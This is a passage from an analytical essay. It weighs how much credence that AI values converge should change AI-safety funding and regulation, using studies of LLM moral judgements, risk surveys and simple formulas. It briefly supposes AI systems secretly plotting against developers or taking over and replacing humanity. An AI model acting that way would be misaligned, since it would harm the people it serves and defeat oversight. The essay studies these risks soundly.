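Models could become more like each other while moving away from us. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to judge 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour on a scale from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong". Each described one kind of offence. For example, a boy who laughs at an amputee offends against care, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year offends against loyalty. Kirgis compared the models' answers with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

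The models ranked the offences roughly as people did, but on average they judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, with the largest difference for loyalty. For almost all the companies, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller or earlier ones.

This seems to conflict with the Moral Machine study, in which larger models came closer to the human average, but the two studies asked about very different things. Kirgis's result is easier to reconcile with that of Mazeika and colleagues, because models can become more like each other while becoming less like humans. In Kirgis's study, models from the same company tended to resemble each other, but there were systematic differences between companies. Kirgis thinks this may be due to how each company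 trains its models after they have learned to predict text, but his study can't show that.

Having moral views far from the average American's doesn't in itself make a system dangerous. A system that is unusually strict about cruelty and unfairness may be safer than one that shares most people's prejudices. Kirgis calls his results preliminary because he had few questions and only one human sample. He also suggests that models may be lenient about disloyalty because companies train them to be honest.

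The result about loyalty is worth taking seriously because a system that cared about all sentient beings and felt no special loyalty to anyone would be a natural candidate for the replacement case. It would have no reason to favor humans just for being human. Kirgis had expected larger models to become more utilitarian, partly because they might extend their moral concern to more beings. But jokes about an employer are very different from the fate of a species, and nothing in the study shows that the models would accept such a replacement.

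### Shared data and moral truth

Capable models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement gives someone who believes in moral truth less support than agreement among independent observers would. Independent observers usually agree because they have all seen the same thing. If twenty students give the same answer in an exam, it may be because the answer is correct or because it was in the textbook they all used, and the textbook would explain their agreement equally well if the answer were wrong.

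We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose you give a 10% probability to the thesis that capable systems converge on moral truth. If the thesis is true, there is a 95% chance that today's models would agree as much as they do. If it is false, they would still have learned from the same data, so the chance might be 90%. After learning that they agree, you should raise your probability only to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%.

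Agreement between systems that had learned from entirely different sources would be much stronger evidence. If there were only a 5% chance of such agreement without a common truth, your probability should rise to about 68%. In principle, researchers could train several systems on no moral writing, or on the literature of societies that had never been in contact, and check whether they reached the same conclusions. Today's models haven't passed such a test. They also share some opinions that are poor candidates for moral truths. For instance, Mazeika and colleagues found that most of their models held similar views on American policy and leaned to the left.

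For the survival test, however, it doesn't matter whether the shared values are true. Nearly everyone who has written anything wants humanity to survive, so models that learn their values from human writing may well learn this one. The training thesis therefore has an advantage over any thesis about moral truth, because its defender doesn't have to rule out hedonistic utilitarianism. But if developers come to train their systems mainly on text written by other AI systems, or on rewards for finishing tasks, the next generation may be less likely to value human survival.

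## How much credence would change priorities

Nobody can be sure that any convergence thesis passes all four tests, so funders and regulators must act on a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 100%.

### Residual risk

Let *c* be someone's credence in sufficient convergence, *r*₁ the probability of catastrophe if there is sufficient convergence, and *r*₀ the probability if there isn't. The residual risk, the probability of catastrophe after she has taken her credence into account, is

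*r* = *c r*₁ + (1 − *c*) *r*₀.

*r*₁ isn't zero, because sufficient convergence covers only "nearly all" systems, and an exception could still get past everyone. Suppose *r*₀ is 10% and *r*₁ is 0.1%.

| Credence in sufficient convergence | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.05% |
| 90% | 1.09% |
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Being 90% confident of convergence may not be enough reason to stop worrying, because it still leaves a 1.09% chance that eight billion people die. That amounts to 87 million expected deaths, which by most estimates is more than the Second World War killed.

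Each extra percentage point of credence lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a larger share of the remaining risk when credence is already high. Raising credence from 50% to 60% cuts the risk by a fifth, while raising it from 89% to 99% cuts it by more than four-fifths. At 99%, about half of the remaining risk comes from *r*₁, so knowing how rare exceptions are becomes as important as knowing whether the thesis is true.

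### Published estimates of the risk

The 10% in this example is close to what many AI researchers say. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, asked in 2023 how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. AI Impacts collected its next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

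Only about one in ten invited researchers replied. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Some current and former employees of these companies are more worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) gives higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

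Forecasters tend to give lower estimates. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five percentage points to AI.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate | Residual risk if *r*₀ were this estimate and *c* were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% | 0.39% |
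| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (median) | 0.59% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% (median) | 1.09% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 18.3% (mean) | 1.92% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction, with no date | About 50% | 5.09% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 7.09% |

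Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because these people were answering different questions. Extinction within three years, for example, is much more specific than disempowerment at any time. But much of the disagreement is real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A reader who can't decide between 3% and 50% is uncertain by a factor of about 17, whereas a 90% credence in convergence lowers the risk by a factor of only about nine.

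Language models agree with each other much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Their agreement is no reason to be more confident in 10%, because the models were trained on much of the same text, probably including earlier surveys.

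A much-quoted figure is based on a milder definition of catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

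None of these estimates is quite *r*₀, which is the risk assuming that there is no sufficient convergence. A researcher who says 10% has presumably allowed for the chance that AI systems will turn out well by default. Her 10% is therefore *r*, and her *r*₀ is higher. If her credence in sufficient convergence is 30%, then

*r*₀ = (*r* − *c r*₁) / (1 − *c*) = (10% − 0.03%) / 0.7 ≈ 14.2%.

If a good argument now raises her credence to 90%, her residual risk should fall to about 1.5%, not to the 1.09% in the first table. Applying the full discount to her 10% would count the first 30% of credence twice, because the 10% already reflects it.

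### When another cause becomes the better use of money

How much to spend on a risk depends on more than its size. A donor also has to ask how far her money would lower the risk, and what else the money could do. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% while their companies go on developing AI.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* concludes that the more confident we are that AI will be aligned, the more we should prioritise competing concerns. Thorstad similarly says that doubts about speculative threats may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. We can use some algebra to work out how much confidence it would take to change priorities.

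Suppose a donor is choosing between AI safety research and malaria nets. Without convergence, a dollar does *k* times as much good in safety research as it does in nets. With convergence, safety research is worthless. The expected value of a dollar of safety research, measured in dollars' worth of nets, is then (1 − *c*)*k*. Nets are the better choice when this is less than 1, which is when

*c* > 1 − 1/*k*.

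If safety research is twice as effective as nets, the donor should switch at a credence of 50%. If it is ten times as effective, she should switch at 90%, and if it is a hundred times as effective, at 99%.

So two donors can agree about convergence and still be right to fund different things. If both have a credence of 80%, the donor whose *k* is 2 should buy nets, while the donor whose *k* is 10 should still fund safety, because even after the discount she values it twice as much as nets.

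To see where *k* might come from, suppose that without convergence a billion dollars of safety research would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%. That saves eight million lives on average. If nets save one life for every $5,000, the same billion would save 200,000 people. *k* is then 40, and the donor should switch at 97.5%. (All these figures are invented.)

*k* also depends on *r*₀. If safety research removes a fixed fraction of the risk, halving *r*₀ also halves *k*, which in this example lowers the switching point from 97.5% to 95%. Someone with LeCun's view of the risk would have little reason to fund safety research even if she were certain that values don't converge.

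Counting future generations, by contrast, raises *k*. Suppose the donor thinks that extinction would prevent a hundred times as many people from ever living as it would kill, and that their lives count as much as ours. Her *k* is then about 4,000, so she shouldn't switch until her credence in convergence reaches 99.975%. Hardly anyone can tell the difference between being 99.9% and 99.99% sure of a philosophical thesis, so in practice no argument for convergence is likely to persuade her to switch.

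If this donor cares mainly about future generations, though, her best alternative to safety research is probably not nets but something else that protects those generations, such as preventing engineered pandemics. The hundredfold multiplier applies to both causes, so it cancels out. If safety research is three times as effective as pandemic prevention, she should switch to pandemic prevention when her credence in convergence reaches 67%, and a good argument for convergence could easily change her mind.

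### Work that is useful either way

The switching formula assumes that safety research is worthless if values converge, but some of it would still be useful. AI systems whose goals leave humanity alive might still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or help an autocrat watch his citizens. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power and false information among the most severe harms. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, five of the 24 risks, including the first two of these, stayed above 10% even when the panel assumed that people would take cost-effective precautions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two more of the eight largest democracies will slide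 into authoritarianism by 2040.

Let *v* be the value of a dollar of safety research if values do converge, again measured in dollars' worth of nets. The expected value of a dollar of safety research is now (1 − *c*)*k* + *cv*, and the donor should switch when

*c* > (*k* − 1) / (*k* − *v*).

| Value kept under convergence (*v*) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
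| 0.5 | 67% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 1 or more | Never | Never | Never |

The bottom row is for research that is at least as good as nets whether or not values converge, so credence in convergence, however high, is not a reason to stop funding it. How much value a project keeps if values converge depends on what it does. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen is about as useful if the chatbot means well, since the chatbot may not realise who is asking. But research into whether systems are secretly plotting against their developers would lose most of its value.

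Another reason *v* is unlikely to be zero is that the residual-risk formula leaves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe even with convergence, and safety research might lower that too. If it removes the same fraction of the risk with or without convergence, *v* is *k* × *r*₁/*r*₀. This is a hundredth of *k*, because the risk without convergence is 10%. For *k* = 10, this raises the switching point only from 90% to 90.9%. But for *k* = 100, *v* is 1, so safety research is as effective as nets even with convergence, and the donor should never switch.

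### Why spending should shift gradually

So far the donor moves all her money at once when her credence passes the switching point. That is right for someone with a thousand dollars, which is too little to affect how useful the next dollar is. But a large foundation, or donors taken together, shouldn't move everything at once, because the first few million dollars go to the best projects and researchers, and later money has to go to weaker ones.

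Let *x* be the share of a budget that goes to safety research, and suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a cause does the same amount of good. The foundation should maximise

(1 − *c*)*k* ln *x* + ln(1 − *x*),

where *k* is now the advantage of safety research when the two causes have equal funding. The best share is

*x* = (1 − *c*)*k* / (1 + (1 − *c*)*k*).

For *k* = 10, safety research should get 91% of the budget if the foundation's credence is zero, 83% if it is 50%, 50% if it is 90%, and 9% if it is 99%. The two causes now get equal shares at 90%, the old switching point. The foundation should move most of the money as its credence rises from 80% to 99%, and even at 99% it should keep funding a few safety projects.

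As confidence in convergence rises, funders should first drop the safety projects that are barely better than the alternative and those that are useful only if AI systems have bad goals. Donors also disagree about *k*, so some would switch before others even if they all had the same evidence.

### Removing safeguards

A government that becomes more confident about convergence might stop requiring companies to test dangerous systems or to limit who can use them. Dropping these requirements should take more confidence than moving the last billion dollars of a research budget, partly because so much more is at stake.

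At a credence of 98%, if the donor whose *k* is 40 moves her billion dollars from safety research to nets, she raises the risk by 2% of 0.1 percentage points, which comes to 160,000 deaths on average. The nets save 200,000 people, so moving the money is slightly better. If removing all the safeguards would double *r*₀ from 10% to 20%, then removing them at the same credence raises the risk by 0.2 points, or 16 million deaths on average.

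Removing safeguards can also do good. If it brought useful AI a year sooner, and this saved ten million people through better medicine, it would be worth doing at a credence above 98.75%. That allows the government half as much doubt as the donor, whose switching point was 97.5%. But if it saved 40 million people, the government would need only 95%. So the arithmetic alone doesn't show that removing safeguards always takes more credence than the donor needs, and someone with high enough hopes for AI could conclude that it takes less. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines a similar question, how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

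She would be overlooking the difference between reversible and irreversible mistakes. If new evidence lowers the donor's credence from 98% to 80% next year, she can go back to funding safety research, having lost a year. But the government can't restore the safeguards if a harmful system has taken over by then. It could have accepted a year's delay and kept them while it learned more.

The confidence may also depend partly on the safeguards. Someone may be 98% sure that AI systems will have good values because companies test their models and retrain the bad ones. If the government then stops requiring tests, and companies stop doing them, her credence should fall. Suppose it falls to 90% while *r*₀ doubles to 20%. The residual risk rises from 0.3% to 2.1%, about seven times as high. A donor who moves one of many billions of dollars is much less likely to undermine her own reasons this way.

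And the people at risk haven't all agreed to it. A donor who misjudges convergence has spent her own money badly, but a company that removes its safeguards exposes everyone else to danger. Regulators usually deal with such cases by setting a maximum risk. IDM reports that many frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require people to reduce it. If *t* is the highest risk that a regulator will tolerate, she needs a credence of at least

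*c* = (*r*₀ − *t*) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁).

With the safeguards gone and *r*₀ at 20%, she would need a credence of about 95.5% in the convergence thesis if she tolerates a risk of up to 1%, and 99.5% if she tolerates only 0.2%. If she tolerates no more than 0.05%, no credence in the thesis would be enough on its own, because the risk is 0.1% even if the thesis is certainly true. The catastrophes that IDM describes might kill a million people, so the tolerable risk of everyone dying should presumably be far lower than the tolerable risk of those catastrophes.

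### From the four tests to a credence

To find *c*, one can estimate the chance that a thesis passes each of the four tests, assuming that it has passed the earlier ones, and multiply. Suppose a reader gives a thesis a 60% chance of covering nearly all the systems that people build. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it governs what they do. If it passes both tests, she gives it a 40% chance of taking effect before dangerous capability, and if it passes that one too, a 60% chance that humans would survive under the shared values. Her credence should be

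0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072,

or about 7%. This lowers a 10% risk only to 9.3%. She should change her funding only if she thought safety research barely better than the alternative, with *k* below about 1.08.

An optimist who gives the thesis 90% on every test ends up with a credence of 66% and a residual risk of 3.5%. That reduction in risk matters, but she should still prefer safety research if *k* is above 3. To reach a high credence in the thesis, she would have to be nearly certain on every test. With four equal estimates, a credence of 90% requires 97.4% on each, and a credence of 99% requires 99.75%.

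### Does splitting a claim make it look too unlikely?

One objection to this method is that people can make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. They are reluctant to give any stage more than about 90%, even when it deserves 99%, and these small underestimates compound. Someone who gives 80% to each of the four tests, then splits every test in two and gives 80% to each part, lowers her overall probability from 41% to 17%, although the claim hasn't changed.

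People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages are true. If we discovered that nearly all AI systems shared certain values and acted on them, we would have learned a lot about AI, and we should probably become more hopeful about the timing as well. Someone who still uses the 40% she would have given before the discovery is multiplying by an unconditional probability when she needs one conditional on the earlier stages.

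The objection has some force, but it applies just as much to staged arguments for catastrophe. Someone who gives 80% to each of Carlsmith's six premises gets a 26% probability of catastrophe, and someone who gives 95% to each gets 74%. *The Economics of p(doom)* illustrates LeCun's optimism with a scenario that has one factor of 0.5 and three of 0.01, so the resulting risk is tiny. A defender of convergence who multiplies the premises of the catastrophe argument to get a small *r*₀ must also multiply the tests for her own thesis.

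She also has to check whether each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith's are, but Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims. That is harmless for his purpose, which is to dispute one premise at a time. But multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the right answer only if the premises are independent. If the same discovery would make several of them true, the product will be too low.

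People can also make the opposite mistake and give the thesis too much credence. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, though it can't be. "AI will be kind because it will be wise" sounds like a single claim, so someone who doesn't split it up can easily give it 60% without noticing that it has to pass four tests.

The method is therefore most useful for comparing the two answers. If someone's immediate credence is 60% and her product is 7%, at least one of them is wrong. Four equal estimates would have to be 88% each to give 60%, so she can ask which of the tests she believes at 88%. She should lower her immediate credence if she can't get near that figure for timing, and raise her product if she gave a test 40% only because it sounded modest.

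### Several routes to convergence

The product also covers only one thesis at a time, but sufficient convergence could come about in several ways. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists nine routes to some relationship between intelligence and goals. In one, people build AI systems as limited services rather than general optimisers. In another, modelling social behaviour is impossible without some real sense of social responsibility. In a third, complex behaviour requires consciousness, and consciousness brings a drive towards something good.

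The formula for the chance of at least one exception also gives the chance that at least one of several independent routes to convergence works. If each route has a 7.2% chance, the result is 20% for three routes and 49% for nine. A reader who gives one thesis 7% and considers no others may therefore be much too pessimistic about convergence in general.

But the routes aren't independent. Several could fail for the same reason, such as AI systems becoming dangerous before their values have had time to converge. Suppose the 40% for timing is a fact about the world that all the routes share, so that either there is enough time for every route or for none. Each route then has an 18% chance of passing the other three tests. The chance that at least one of nine works is

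0.4 × (1 − 0.82⁹) ≈ 33%,

and however many routes people think of, it can't exceed 40%.

Some of the nine routes could also end badly for humans. On the last, for example, AI systems end up with morally better goals that humans might not survive. A defender of convergence should therefore count only the routes that could pass the survival test. The post's author, who isn't a moral realist, finds the last route and one other implausible.

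### What philosophers believe

Surveys of philosophers cover two premises of the argument from moral knowledge, which seems to offer a shortcut to setting a credence in it. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 65.35% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism. He describes the premises as reasonably popular.

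The argument needs both premises, and the two percentages don't determine how many metaethicists hold both. The share is at most 41.18%, the proportion who are internalists. Assuming that the same people answered both questions, it is at least 65.35% + 41.18% − 100%, or about 6.5%. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27%. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which suggests that the actual share is below 27%.

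A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *how many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis*, tried to count the overlap directly from public answers to the 2009 survey. Among respondents with a definite position, about 34% held both views, and the author inferred that the other 66% accept the orthogonality thesis. The 34% figure is higher than Dung's remark would suggest, but it covers philosophers in general and excludes the undecided.

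Commenters on the post objected that someone can reject orthogonality without being a realist or an internalist, and that philosophers may have had only humans in mind when they answered the question about motivation. The author agreed and widened his estimate to between 50% and 80%. The example of the amoralist also shows that internalism could be true without letting us predict how a superintelligence would behave.

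Even a perfect count would give the share of philosophers who hold a view, not the probability that it is true. If 41 of 100 jurors think a defendant is guilty, the chance that he is guilty need not be 41%. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, and each juror independently has a 55% chance of being right, the chance of guilt is only about 3%, because 59 of 100 such jurors are unlikely to be wrong. But if the 59 all relied on the same lying witness, their votes are weak evidence of innocence, and the chance of guilt could be much higher. Philosophers aren't independent either, since they read the same books and train one another's students, and nobody knows how reliable they are about morality.

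The percentages also don't show how sure each person is. "Accept or lean towards" covers both philosophers who are nearly certain of realism and those who find it slightly more plausible than not. On PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page, which gives the answers of philosophers in all fields, 41.01% favour internalism and 39.33% favour externalism, while nearly 12% are undecided. In departments that the survey covered in both 2009 and 2020, support for internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6%, although the truth about moral motivation presumably didn't change.

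Survey figures are still some evidence. Someone who knows nothing about metaethics shouldn't give internalism a credence of 1% when two-fifths of the specialists favour it. But even if she took the highest possible overlap, 41%, as her credence in sufficient convergence, and ignored the objections to internalism and the other tests, she would lower a 10% risk only to 5.9%. She should then move her money away from safety research only if she had previously thought it less than 1.7 times as effective as the alternative.
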